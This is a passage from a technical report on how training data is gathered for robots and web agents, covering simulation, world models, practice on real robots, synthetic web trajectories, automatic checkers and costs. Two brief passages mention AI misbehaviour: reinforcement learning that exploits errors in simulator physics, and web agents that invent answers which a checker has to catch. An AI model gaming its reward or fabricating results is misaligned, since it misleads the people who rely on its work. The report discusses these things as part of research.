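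At an hour of recordings per task, a robot that does 1,000 different tasks needs about 1,000 hours. Twenty robot designs would need 20,000 hours, about as much as all public robot recordings combined. The total could be much lower if later tasks need less data than the first because the model has already learned to control that robot's body. *EgoScale* supports this, since four hours of robot data spread over 344 tasks prepared its model to learn new ones from a single demonstration. But that model scored 0.55 on the bottles, far below the reliability that GEN-1 reached with an hour of data per task.

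## Simulators, learned world models and robots' own practice

Recording even an hour of data per task takes someone's time, and skilled operators rarely make the mistakes that a robot has to learn to correct. Developers can avoid some of this work by having a computer or the robot itself attempt the task. A physics simulator calculates the result of each attempt, a world model trained on earlier recordings predicts it, and a robot practising on its own carries out the attempt physically.

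### Multiplying demonstrations in a simulator

A physics simulator is a program that calculates how objects move when forces act on them and draws what a robot's cameras would see. Its action labels are exact and resetting a scene takes almost no time, so collecting data wastes far less time than it does with real robots.

People usually supply a few demonstrations by steering the simulated robot, and software such as MimicGen adapts them to new scenes. It cuts each demonstration into segments that involve one object, such as reaching for a cup. Let $O$ be the cup's pose in the demonstration, $O'$ its pose in the new scene, and $G_t$ the gripper's pose at moment $t$. The gripper's new pose is then

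$$G'_t=O'\,O^{-1}\,G_t$$

which keeps the gripper in the same place relative to the cup. If the cup stands 10 centimetres further left, the whole reach shifts 10 centimetres left. Joining the adapted segments gives a new trajectory.

Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, used this method to train a robot arm and a humanoid on six real tasks. For each humanoid task, they recorded 20 real demonstrations and 10 simulated ones, then expanded the simulated set to 1,000. For each arm task, they used 50 real demonstrations and 10,000 simulated ones. The simulated scenes contained the same robot and the same kinds of objects as the real scenes but were not exact copies.

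With real data alone, the robots succeeded in 45.3% of trials on average. Adding the matching simulations raised this to 81.1%. Adding simulated datasets that other projects had made for different purposes worked nearly as well (76.8%), and using both gave 83.2%. One easy task, closing a cupboard door, inflates these gains because its success rate went from 10% to 100%. Without it, the average rises from 52% to 80%.

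The mix of data matters. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}$$

where the two terms are the errors on simulated and real examples, and $\alpha$ is in effect the share of training examples that come from the simulator. On a task that involved moving a cup, 99% worked best. Higher shares reduced success from 95% to as little as 60%, and an even split was also worse. A share of 99% is less extreme than it sounds, because 98% of the demonstrations for this task were simulated. At that setting, training uses each real demonstration about half as often as each simulated one. With an even split it would use each real one fifty times as often, which probably encourages the model to memorise them.

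Simulated data also filled gaps in the real recordings, raising the humanoid's success with unfamiliar objects from 10% to 80%. But when the simulated camera's placement didn't roughly match the real one's, success on the cup task fell from 95% to 70%, slightly more than it fell when nine-tenths of the simulated demonstrations were discarded.

### Why simulated walking transfers better than simulated grasping

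Simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but it is unreliable for handling objects. In the online version of his editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), Goldberg explains that handling depends on changing contacts, slight bending of materials, and friction that varies with microscopic features of a surface. Engineers can hardly measure these, let alone model them accurately.

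A simple grasp shows how sensitive the result can be. Two fingers that each press with force $F$ can hold up an object of mass $m$ only if

$$2\mu F\ge mg$$

where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A 300-gram glass of water weighs about 2.9 newtons. If $\mu$ is 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 2.9 newtons, but if the glass is wet and $\mu$ is 0.3, it takes 4.9. A robot that learned to press with 4 newtons in a simulator would drop the wet glass. Pressing much harder would solve that problem but crush a paper cup.

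Simulator errors matter less for walking than for handling objects, because a foot usually lands on a hard floor that stays where it is, and the next step can correct a slightly bad one. Developers can also vary the simulated friction and weight from run to run, a technique called domain randomisation, so that the model learns to cope with a range of values. This is easier when a few numbers describe most of the uncertainty than in a kitchen, where hundreds of objects have their own shapes, surfaces and stiffness.

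Maddukuri and colleagues mostly avoided the hardest physics in their experiments. The cup in their pouring task held a ping-pong ball, and most of the other tasks involved picking up and putting down objects. They acknowledge that liquids and soft objects remain difficult to simulate, and they left precise insertion for later work. Their results are good evidence that robots can learn where to reach from simulation, but weaker evidence that they can learn how much force to use when gripping.

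Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, is more optimistic. He expects developers to rebuild real scenes in conventional simulators, train simulated robots there with reinforcement learning, and transfer what they learn to real ones. He points out that language models became more reliable when developers added reinforcement learning to imitation, and argues that people can't keep correcting robots by hand for every new task. But the comparison with language models is imperfect, because a grasp that works in a simulator may fail on a real table, whereas a correct answer to a maths problem is correct everywhere. Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because it rewards any method that works in the simulator, including methods that depend on errors in its physics.

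### Training on predicted video

A world model learns how scenes change from recordings, so nobody has to write equations for a towel. It can therefore produce examples of tasks that are hard to simulate. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, did this in four steps:

1. They trained an existing video generator further on recordings of a particular robot, so that it learned how that robot looks and moves.
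2. They gave the generator a starting photograph and an instruction, and it produced a video of the robot carrying out the instruction.
3. An inverse dynamics model, trained on recordings of the same robot, estimated the actions between pairs of frames in the video.
4. They trained a robot model on the generated images and estimated actions.

The third step is needed because this generator takes an instruction, not a sequence of actions, so its videos have no action labels. The inverse dynamics model predicts a short block of actions, then repeats this from the next frame until it has labelled the whole video.

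The generated data raised success rates on nine real-world tasks, including folding towels and wiping up liquid, with only 10 to 25 real demonstrations per task. The average rose from 37% to 46.4% on a humanoid, from 23% to 37% on a Franka arm, and from 21% to 45.5% on a cheap SO-100 arm.

More surprisingly, the robot also learned some actions that nobody had demonstrated. Jang's team trained the video generator on 2,884 recordings of the humanoid picking things up and putting them down in one laboratory, then used it to generate 50 videos for each of 14 new actions, such as using a vacuum cleaner. A robot model trained only on these videos scored 43.2% on average, compared with 11.2% for one trained on the original recordings. The scores include some partial credit, which is why the second model scored above zero. In rooms that were new to the robot, the average rose from zero to 28.5%.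 Results varied widely between actions. The robot succeeded 90% of the time at hitting a keyboard and 10% of the time at closing a lunchbox.

Generating the videos for one dataset of 240,000 examples took 1,500 chips 54 hours, or about 20 chip-minutes per example. At an illustrative $1 per chip-hour, each example costs about 34 cents, compared with commercial list prices of $1 to $3 for a real robot episode. People also had to photograph the starting scenes, though this is much quicker than teleoperation.

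### When the predictions are wrong

A generated video can show a cup rising even though the gripper never quite touched it. The inverse dynamics model will still label the frames with plausible movements, because it estimates only how the robot moved, not whether that movement could have lifted the cup. A robot trained on the labelled video may learn to close its gripper too early and lift nothing.

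Jang and colleagues scored eight versions of video generators on whether their videos followed instructions and obeyed physics. Generators with higher scores tended to produce better training data for a simulated robot. The best scored only 73 out of 100 for obeying physics with new objects and 65 with new actions. Developers could discard implausible videos, but the AI models that did the scoring sometimes misjudged physical realism.

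A robot can also use a world model to plan. In *RoboJEPA* (October 2026), the robot receives a picture of the finished task. A search program generates many sequences of movements, and the world model predicts where each would lead. The program keeps the sequences whose predicted results are closest to the picture, tries variations on them, and sends the best to the robot. The model predicts a compressed description of the scene instead of every pixel, which takes less computing.

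The team trained models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on 23 public datasets, which contain 6,692 hours of robot actions. Prediction error followed the formula

$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{\alpha-\gamma\ln C}$$

where $C$ is the amount of computing used in training, $E$ is the error that more computing can't remove, and $A$, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are fitted constants. In simulated tests, abilities appeared at different amounts of computing. The robot could move its gripper to a target after about $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations of training and keep hold of an object on the way after about $3\times10^{20}$. Pushing an object towards a target took about $10^{22}$, a hundred times as much as the simplest movement.

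Larger models also did better on a real arm. The largest grasped an object in 67% of trials, lifted it in 50%, and picked it up and placed it elsewhere in 27%. The team trained none of its models specifically for these tasks. $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 53% of pick-and-place trials but in none of the lifting trials. The comparison is loose because $\pi_{0.5}$ had trained further on DROID, which contains few examples of lifting, and received written instructions instead of a picture.

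Small prediction errors can build up because the model uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. At first the team trained it to predict two steps ahead in this way, and larger models often did no better than smaller ones on a task that required reaching around an obstacle. Training on ten steps, with sharper images, reduced the error and made larger models reliably better than smaller ones. The search for a plan can also favour a bad movement because the model overestimates how well it will work. Replanning after every movement limits the effect of these errors, but planning several steps with the largest model takes several seconds even when the computation is split across several chips.

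World models still need robot data. The *RoboJEPA* team reused its recordings many times, and its fitted curves suggest that the largest models were close to the lowest error this dataset allows. The team expects further progress to depend on more varied recordings of robots handling objects.

Robots can get some of the benefit of video prediction from training alone. In *GeoSem-WAM*, Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict both future video and actions, then skipped the video prediction when the robot was working. It succeeded in 98.6% of trials on a standard set of simulated tasks, about the same as a model that generates video as it goes. Predicting video seems to help partly by teaching the model how objects move.

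### Practice on real robots

A real robot can't get the physics wrong, but it can only practise in real time. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, combined demonstrations with the robot's own attempts and with corrections from operators who took over when it made a mistake. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure. A second model, called a value function, then learned to estimate how many steps remained before success, as a negative number. The team used it to judge the robot's movements by their advantage:

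$$A_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'}+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

Here $V(o_t)$ is the estimated value of the situation at step $t$, and $r$ is $-1$ for each ordinary step. Suppose the value function predicts that a robot making espresso needs 100 more steps. If the prediction is 30 more steps after the robot has taken 50, the advantage is $-50-30+100=20$, because the robot made 70 steps of progress in 50. If the robot instead fumbles the coffee during those 50 steps and the prediction rises to 200, the advantage is $-50-200+100=-150$.

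During training, a text label marked each movement's advantage as positive if it exceeded a threshold for the task, and negative otherwise. The team labelled all human corrections as positive. The model learned from both kinds of movement, so the labels made even failed attempts useful. In use, the developers asked the model for positive movements.

Practice more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The robots succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry, which the team tested with button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

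Four robots practiced folding T-shirts and shorts, making 300 attempts without corrections in each of two rounds, and successful folds per hour rose by about half. Box assembly took 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. Boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round and doubled after the second. If no attempt ran past the ten-minute limit that the team used in its tests, the two rounds of box assembly took at most 320 robot-hours. That is far more than GEN-1's hour of recordings per task, though GEN-1 also had more pretraining and some reinforcement learning. People still had to judge the attempts, correct some of them and reset the scene.

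One model's practice can also improve other models. Physical Intelligence's *$\pi_{0.7}$* (2026) describes a later, single general model trained partly on recordings of the specialists' practice, labelled for speed and quality. It matched the specialists' success rates on laundry, espresso and boxes, and sometimes worked faster. Similar labels made it possible to train on clumsy attempts by other models without making $\pi_{0.7}$ clumsy by default.

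The company also taught $\pi_{0.7}$ a task by talking to it. The robot could not finish loading a sweet potato into an air fryer from a single instruction, but it did much better when somebody explained each step. The developers then trained another model to produce these explanations, so the robot could do the task alone. This took no further teleoperation, although the robot's earlier training data included a few air fryers.

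### Data from robots at work

Practice costs much less when a customer pays for the work. A robot that sorts parcels all day can record every attempt, and developers can use the recordings to make it faster or teach it a related job. Better robots attract more customers, whose robots record more attempts. Roboticists call this loop a data flywheel.

Goldberg's main examples are Ambi Robotics and Waymo, which runs robot taxis. Ambi took about four years to collect its 22 years of data, which cover 100 million packages at roughly seven seconds each. Its machines drop a package a few times an hour, and people then help. Waymo's cars similarly request guidance from remote operators in unfamiliar situations. Both companies have used their data to teach their machines related skills, such as stacking packages at Ambi and merging onto highways at Waymo.

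The loop is hard to start because nobody will pay for a robot that fails too often to be useful. Goldberg therefore recommends combining learned models with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering. Engineers split the problem into modules, such as one that calculates joint angles and another that plans a path around obstacles. They can test, repair or replace each module separately, and can often guarantee what it will do. A parcel sorter might use a learned model to decide where to grasp and a conventional program to move the arm there, so it would need training data only for choosing the grasp.

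Goldberg doesn't expect this arrangement to last. He accepts computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that methods based on large amounts of data eventually beat hand-designed ones, and he thinks general-purpose robots will come from data-based methods. He disagrees about the timing. He co-founded Ambi, so he has a commercial interest in this view, but the company's 22 years of data are also good evidence for it.

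More recent deployments suggest that conventional engineering isn't the only way to start. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) reports that by October 2026, partners were using the company's models to control a wheel loader in Utah and other robots in a range of industries. One partner refined a model over four days and used it to deburr spacers for its own robots. Partners usually collected demonstrations, trained the model, tested it, and used its failures to decide what to record next. Physical Intelligence has also published an account from a company whose order-packing robots worked faster and succeeded more often with each new model, but which still has a team that steps in remotely. Human backup can thus do some of the job that Goldberg assigns to engineering, though it means paying more wages.

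### Whether narrow jobs provide enough variety

The world had over four million industrial robot arms in 2023, yet they produced little data useful for training a general-purpose robot. Companies save few of the recordings, partly because a welding robot, for example, repeats nearly the same movement all day. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a blog post on the economics of robot fleets, makes the same point about most deployed robots, including those that carry goods around warehouses.

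Ambi's machines handle different packages, but in much the same surroundings. Lin and colleagues found that extra demonstrations in the same places soon stop helping, so data from another hundred million packages would probably do little to help a robot open a fridge.

They could still make a parcel sorter very reliable. At three drops an hour, 22 years of operation would include more than half a million dropped packages. That is more failures than any laboratory could practically stage, and developers can use them to see exactly where the current model goes wrong.

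A company can collect more varied training data from many narrow jobs than from one large one. Physical Intelligence is trying this by letting other firms adapt its models to their own robots, in settings from kitchens to construction sites. The work at each site may be repetitive, but a hundred different sites would cover many objects and movements. The benefit to a general model depends on whether customers share their recordings. A firm that has spent months teaching a robot to pack its products may not want its competitors to get the same skill.

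The blog post estimates how large a varied fleet would have to be to collect two trillion useful tokens, about the amount of text used to train the language model Llama 2. If a robot produces ten useful tokens a second for a tenth of the time, this takes roughly 70,000 robot-years, or 70 years with 1,000 robots. The post then divides by ten for simulated data and by ten again for human video, which gives about eight months. Dividing twice overstates the saving. If every year of robot data comes with ten years of simulation and ten of human video, the total is 21 years of data, not 100, and the project takes more than three years.

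Even that figure assumes that an hour of simulation is worth as much as an hour on a real robot, and that all 1,000 robots do varied work. The post puts the cost at around a billion dollars, which a few companies could afford. Finding enough different jobs for the robots may be harder, since customers will pay only for those the robots can already do.

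## Where web agents' training examples come from

The web supplied language models with their text, but it holds few records of how people use it. When a passenger books a flight, the airline's site shows an empty form and the passenger later receives a confirmation, but hardly anyone keeps the twenty screens and clicks in between, or a note of what the passenger wanted. Website owners log some clicks for their own use, but a click without the screen or the goal makes a poor training example. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a report on a family of small web agents from Microsoft, concludes that no naturally occurring dataset captures realistic tasks with many steps.

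Developers instead record people, work out the clicks in existing screen recordings, or have AI models do the tasks.

### Recording people at work

In Mind2Web, an early dataset from 2023, people demonstrated tasks on real websites. It has only 1,009 training tasks, but *SynWeaver* (Wang, Hao and Yang, 2026) still used them as a reference for measuring the variety of newer data. Such datasets are slow to make because a single task can take dozens of steps, and someone may have to annotate and explain most of them (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, *Fara-7B*, 2025).

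The tasks also go out of date. *WebSTAR* (He, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) started with 2,111 tasks from Mind2Web and a similar collection, but had to drop 37% of them because sites no longer loaded, had changed addresses, or had begun requiring visitors to prove they were human.

A recording shows what somebody clicked but not why. *CoT-Factory* (Zhu, Liu et al., 2026) measured how much this can matter by training a small model on command-line tasks. Before training, the model succeeded about 18% of the time. Training on trajectories that included written reasoning raised this to 28%, but training on the same actions without the reasoning lowered it to 3%. Training on reasoning that a second model reconstructed from the actions recovered most of the gain. OpenCUA similarly used a model to write explanations for its human demonstrations.

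Web agents may depend less on written reasoning. When He and colleagues added it to the training data for a seven-billion-parameter agent, the agent's success rate on a first attempt hardly changed (44.8% without it, 43.3% with it), but its chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts rose from 57.2% to 64.2%.

A large employer can collect recordings without hiring demonstrators. In April 2026 Meta told its staff that it would log their keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI models. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that the company argued "our models need real examples of how people actually use them". Like the seamstress with a head camera, the employees were doing the work anyway, so each extra hour of recording would have cost Meta little.

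The employees objected that the software could capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared they were training their replacements. More than 1,800 signed a petition, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta first let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Then an engineer discovered that people across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations. Meta had suspended the programme by 22 June, when Washenko's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (2026) was published, and it was still suspended two months later. The company hasn't said whether it trained any models on the recordings.

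### Working out the clicks in a video

People have uploaded millions of hours of screen recordings, including tutorials, coding livestreams and video games. These recordings lack labels for the user's actions, such as key presses and mouse movements, but an inverse dynamics model can estimate them from the video. OpenAI did this for the game Minecraft in its 2022 Video PreTraining (VPT) work. It trained an inverse dynamics model on a small amount of play by contractors, used that model to label online videos, and then trained an agent to imitate the labelled play. When choosing an action, the agent could use only the last six seconds of video, which is too short for most office work.

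The largest such effort for general computer use appears to be FDM-1, a February 2026 model from the San Francisco company Standard Intelligence. According to the company's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, contractors labelled 40,000 hours of screen recordings. The company trained an inverse dynamics model on these and used it to label 11 million hours, 275 times as much. At the American packing wage of $17.44 an hour, 40,000 hours of work would cost about $700,000, and 11 million hours about $192 million.

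Labelling a recording is easier than deciding what to do next, because the labeller can see what happens afterwards. If a "K" appears on the screen, somebody probably pressed the K key. Copying text may leave no visible trace, but the labeller can infer it when the same text appears elsewhere a minute later. FDM-1's labeller first fills in the actions it is most confident about, then uses them to help infer the ambiguous ones.

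Standard Intelligence compared agents trained on the estimated labels with agents trained on the contractors' data. The agents trained on estimated labels did better on tests of mouse control and of operating menus and buttons. They improved more slowly on typing and verbal tests, which the company attributes to labelling errors. A slightly misplaced mouse movement may still reach the button, but one wrong letter makes a password fail.

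Standard Intelligence's collection of eleven million hours of video is more than ten times the size of the largest collection of first-person video for robots. Its running time is about three quarters of the time it would take to read GPT-3's training text. The company claims that computing power, not data, now limits computer-using agents. This seems premature, because it trained FDM-1 on only a portion of the collection and evaluated it on its own tests, such as hitting targets and making shapes in design software, rather than on standard web tasks. Public video also covers some tasks poorly. People upload many recordings of gaming and film editing but few of tasks such as filing an insurance claim.

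Smaller projects show the benefit more clearly. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) turned 39,000 YouTube videos into 1.52 million labelled steps. Training on these raised an agent's success rate on a standard set of desktop tasks from 9.3% to 15.8%. p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* is a free labelling model trained on volunteers' Mac recordings paired with logs of their input. It processes two seconds of video at a time, so it would miss most links between copying and pasting.

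An agent can also use a labelled tutorial without training on it. *Watch and Learn* finds videos relevant to the current task and gives the agent their steps as examples. *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (2025) studies how to choose such examples while the agent is working.

### How FaraGen makes a trajectory

Many websites have no tutorials, or only outdated ones. Developers can fill this gap by having a strong AI model carry out tasks on real sites and training a smaller model on its successful attempts. These attempts, or trajectories, are called synthetic because no person performed them, even though the sites are real. FaraGen, the system that produced the training data for Microsoft's Fara-7B agent, generates them in four stages.

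It first uses a language model to guess what visitors to a web page want, based on the page's address, and to propose a matching task. For a page about a film, for example, the model suggests booking two tickets at a particular cinema. It keeps only tasks that are useful, clearly specified, possible without logging in, and checkable by a program. Without these rules, up to 29% of the proposed tasks, such as making a phone call, were impossible or uncheckable. About two thirds of the training tasks came from a looser method, in which an agent explored a randomly chosen site and revised the task as it learned what the site could do.

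Two models then attempt the task together, one planning and the other controlling the browser. The planner compares the screens before and after each action to see whether it worked. It also checks for loops, since the most common failure is repeating the same actions without making progress. The planner stops the attempt before any step that would commit a real user, such as paying or submitting personal details.

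Three automatic checkers then examine the result. The first checks whether the actions and final answer fit the task. The second awards points for each requirement and passes attempts that earn at least 80%. The third checks the screenshots for evidence, so it can catch an agent that invents, for example, the number of calories in a recipe.

Finally, FaraGen discards failed attempts. Most attempts fail, especially long ones. In one large group of exploratory tasks, which averaged five actions, 43% of attempts passed, compared with 13% for hotel searches and 3% for flights. Using a commercial service to host the browser sessions raised the pass rate for flights to 11%, which suggests that many of the failures had more to do with browser and website problems than with the model's reasoning.

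The finished dataset has 145,603 trajectories from 70,117 web domains, or about two per site. *Explorer*, an earlier dataset, has 94,000 trajectories, with fewer than two per site. Covering many sites is probably useful, just as recording in many kitchens helps a robot more than recording repeatedly in one. But two tasks cover very little of what a large website can do. The filter also skews the data towards easy tasks. FaraGen's trajectories average 6.9 steps, and fewer than 3,000 involve flights.

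Some bad examples get through as well. The checkers agreed with human judges on 83.3% of attempts. They passed 16.7% of the attempts that people judged failures and rejected 18.4% of those that people judged successes. At these rates, if 80 of 100 attempts succeeded, the checkers would pass about 65 good attempts and 3 bad ones. If only 20 succeeded, they would pass about 16 good attempts and 13 bad ones, so nearly half of the accepted examples would be wrong. The error rates may differ on hard tasks, but a checker that works well on easy tasks can still produce poor data on hard ones.

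Fara-7B's training examples stop before payment and don't show what happens after a purchase or a successful login. Awadallah and colleagues warn that the model may not behave as expected beyond those points.

### Choosing which steps to learn from

An agent can complete a task despite making many mistakes. It might open the wrong menu, close it, scroll past the answer and scroll back. A filter that checks only the result would keep these steps, and the student model would learn to repeat them.

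He and colleagues filtered individual steps instead. They had OpenAI's computer-use model attempt each of 1,326 tasks 16 times and kept the 13,338 attempts, out of about 21,000, that another model judged successful. A grading model then scored every step from 0 to 10, taking into account whether a different action would have worked better. By this strict standard, fewer than half of the steps in the successful attempts were correct.

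The student still saw the bad steps, but training didn't reward it for imitating them. Leaving out the details of the input, the error was

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{n=1}^{T} m_n\,\log \pi_\theta(a_n\mid \text{history})$$

where $a_n$ is the teacher's action at step $n$, including its written reasoning, and $m_n$ is 1 if the step scored above 5 and 0 otherwise. If the teacher opened the wrong menu and then closed it, the student learned to close the menu but not to open it. The filter therefore keeps the recovery without teaching the mistake.

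An agent trained on all 97,000 steps from the successful attempts had a 29.9% success rate on live websites. Training on only the 46,000 good steps gave 39.6%, so including the other 51,000 lowered the success rate.

Failed attempts can contain useful steps too. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-Grained Evaluation* (2026) describes how Logeswaran, Kim and colleagues at LG AI Research recovered these steps. They broke each task into requirements, such as the city, dates and number of guests for a hotel booking, and kept each attempt up to the point where it had met the most requirements. If the agent had stopped early, they rewrote the task to ask only for what it had achieved. Only about 16,000 of the 150,000 attempts succeeded completely, but about 65,000 had a usable beginning.

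An agent trained on these partial successes completed 29.9% of booking tasks, compared with 25.0% for one trained only on complete successes. But training on every attempt, including failures, gave 29.4%. The amount of data seems to have mattered more than careful filtering here, whereas filtering mattered more in WebSTAR. WebSTAR's larger dataset already excluded failed attempts, and its filter removed individual bad steps, which LG's method could leave in.

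### Exploring more of each website

A model that suggests tasks from a site's home page will overlook functions deeper in the site. Random clicking reaches some of them, but it is repetitive and often misses menus that open only on a click. It can also lead a model to invent tasks. After one click on a "reviews" tab, a model might propose finding a review that doesn't exist.

*AutoSurfer* (Faisal, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explores sites more systematically. It keeps a queue of pages to visit, opens nested menus, and records what it has already tried. On a page that lists hundreds of forums, it samples a couple of links instead of following them all. It also saves the path to each function and gives it to the model that writes the task. An agent trained on the resulting data completed 24.23% of tasks on WebArena, a set of test websites, compared with 19.59% for the best earlier method.

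SynWeaver, from August 2026, first builds a map of each site. For the five WebArena sites, the map used to generate tasks contained 559 distinct page states and 794 transitions between them. A teacher model then attempts tasks based on these transitions. If a task is impossible, a stronger model can change the task and remove useless steps from the recorded attempt, or trajectory. This made many otherwise wasted attempts usable. After checking, 99.5% of trajectories were usable, compared with 90.6% when the team revised tasks and trajectories separately.

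Wang and colleagues also varied the number of trajectories:

| Trajectories | Success rate | Tasks completed out of 226 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.16% | 32 |
| 413 | 14.16% | 32 |
| 826 | 19.91% | 45 |
| 1,755 | 20.80% | 47 |
| 2,581 | 23.89% | 54 |

The first 413 trajectories added nothing to what the model had learned from descriptions of the sites' pages and buttons, although doubling the data from 413 to 826 looks impressive. With the next increase, which improved coverage of only two of the five sites, the model completed two more tasks. The test had so few tasks that much of this unevenness could be due to chance.

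Overall, the failure rate fell slowly, from 85.8% with 413 trajectories to 76.1% with 2,581. A power law through those two points has an exponent of about 0.07, so halving the failure rate would take tens of thousands of times as much data. Xiaomi's robot improved much faster with more data, with an exponent of about 0.3. But the web agent's student was a small model and all its tasks came from five sites, so the failure rate might fall faster with a better student or a wider range of sites.

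### What a synthetic trajectory costs

| Method | Stated cost | Steps per trajectory | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynWeaver (2026) | $0.085 | 5.5 | 1.5 cents |
| *Explorer* (2025) | $0.28 per success | 7.7 | 3.6 cents |
| FaraGen (2025) | $0.59–$1.08 | 19 | 3.1–5.7 cents |

FaraGen's trajectories look much more expensive than the others mainly because the ones used to estimate their cost were longer. Awadallah and colleagues based the estimate on 600 trajectories averaging about 19 steps, but those in the finished dataset average 6.9. If cost rises in proportion to length, the trajectories in the dataset cost 21 to 39 cents each, or $31,000 to $57,000 in total.

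The total could be higher if the estimate leaves out the cost of failures. *Explorer* reports an average cost of 15 cents per attempt, or 28 cents per successful attempt once failures are included. If each attempt cost $1, a usable trajectory would cost about $9 at FaraGen's 11% yield for flights, although attempts that crash early cost less.

The cheapest method replaces real websites with generated pages. *Synatra* (2024) had a language model turn tutorials and other indirect sources into demonstrations, and generate the pages to go with them, for 3.1 cents per usable example. These pages can look like real ones but behave differently.

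Paying a person might not cost much more than using FaraGen. At $17.44 an hour, a five-minute attempt costs $1.45, before annotation and management. But FaraGen could complete 600 attempts an hour on 40 machines, and 50 people would be needed to match that at five minutes per attempt. A synthetic web trajectory also costs no more than a short robot episode at commercial list prices, and its cost should fall as AI models become cheaper to run.

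### Can a student surpass its teacher?

Distillation means training a smaller model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. The student can perform nearly as well as the teacher and costs much less to run. The teacher for Fara-1.5 was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which completed 83.4% of tasks on Online-Mind2Web, a test on popular live websites. The students, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, completed 57.3%, 63.4% and 72.3% respectively. On a harder test that required the correct final result, the teacher scored 57.4% and the best student 40.2%. Awadallah and colleagues describe the teacher's score as an approximate upper bound for this kind of training.

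The bound is only approximate because filtering can make the training data better than the teacher's average attempt. If the teacher completes a task with probability $p$, the chance of getting at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With 16 attempts per task, as in WebSTAR, a teacher that succeeds 20% of the time has a 97% chance of producing at least one good example. The chance falls to 15% for a task that the teacher completes 1% of the time, and more attempts don't help if the teacher never succeeds. A student trained on the good examples might learn to do reliably what its teacher does only occasionally.

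LG's agent did surpass its teacher. The 24-billion-parameter student completed 29.9% of the booking tasks, while the best teacher, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, completed 22.5%, a difference of about nine tasks out of 120. Filtering explains little of this difference, since training on all attempts gave almost the same result. The teacher was a general-purpose model working from three examples in its prompt, so the student may have benefited mostly from specialising in web tasks. The student's earlier training may also have helped. The comparison can't rule this out because it omits the student's score before it learned from the teacher.

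Surpassing a teacher that already specialises in computer use would be much harder. The student also can't always copy the teacher's best methods. For Fara-1.5, Awadallah and colleagues stopped GPT-5.4 from using complicated web addresses to skip parts of a site, because this is hard for smaller models to imitate. Leading developers often withhold their models' reasoning, so the student learns from the teacher's clicks without the reasoning behind them.

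A better teacher model raises the limit. Replacing FaraGen's original pair of models with GPT-5.4 increased success on Online-Mind2Web from 67% to 83%, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. But a company training the strongest model has no better one to copy. It can train on its own model's successful attempts, which improves reliability on tasks the model sometimes completes but provides no examples of how to complete tasks it always fails.

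To improve further, a web agent needs demonstrations from people or trial and error on scored tasks. According to Standard Intelligence, developers before FDM-1 usually trained models on screenshots annotated by contractors, then used reinforcement learning in practice environments. Meta's programme is further evidence that synthetic data isn't enough, because the company wanted recordings of its own employees even though it could have paid for synthetic trajectories from other companies' models. When it announced the programme, Meta told staff that AI models were good at coding but still lacked basic skills such as choosing from dropdown menus.

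Developers can use human recordings to build practice websites, as well as to give agents clicks to copy. For Fara-1.5, people recorded themselves using a website, and a coding agent used the recordings to build a working replica. After three to five rounds of human corrections, GPT-5.4 could send emails and complete bookings there without affecting anyone. Six such replicas supplied about 250,000 training steps.

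## Practice environments and automatic checking for web agents

A web agent can learn from recordings what somebody else clicked, but it needs somewhere to try its own clicks to find out whether they work. The replicas that Microsoft built for Fara-1.5 served mainly as a place for GPT-5.4 to produce demonstrations. An agent can also practise in such replicas and learn from its own results.

### The training loop

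A practice task consists of an instruction, a starting state and a verifier. Suppose the instruction is to move a meeting to Thursday. The starting state is a copy of a calendar website with particular meetings in it, and the verifier is a short program that looks up the meeting's date in the copy's database. Training repeats four steps:

1. Software resets the copy to its starting state.
2. The agent attempts the task several times, each time in a separate session. Its choices are partly random, so the attempts differ.
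3. The verifier gives each attempt a score between 0 and 1.
4. Training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable.

*CUA-Gym*, published in May 2026 by researchers at the University of Hong Kong and Alibaba, compares each attempt with the others at the same task. If $r_i$ is an attempt's score, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, the attempt's advantage is

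$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of $-0.58$. A single success in eight has an advantage of 2.65, so rare successes have more influence. Leaving out a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, training then maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

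where $G$ is the number of attempts and $\rho_i$ is the ratio of an attempt's probability under the updated model to its probability under the old one, adjusted for length. For a successful attempt, raising $\rho_i$ above $1+\varepsilon$ brings no further benefit. This stops one lucky attempt from changing the model too much.

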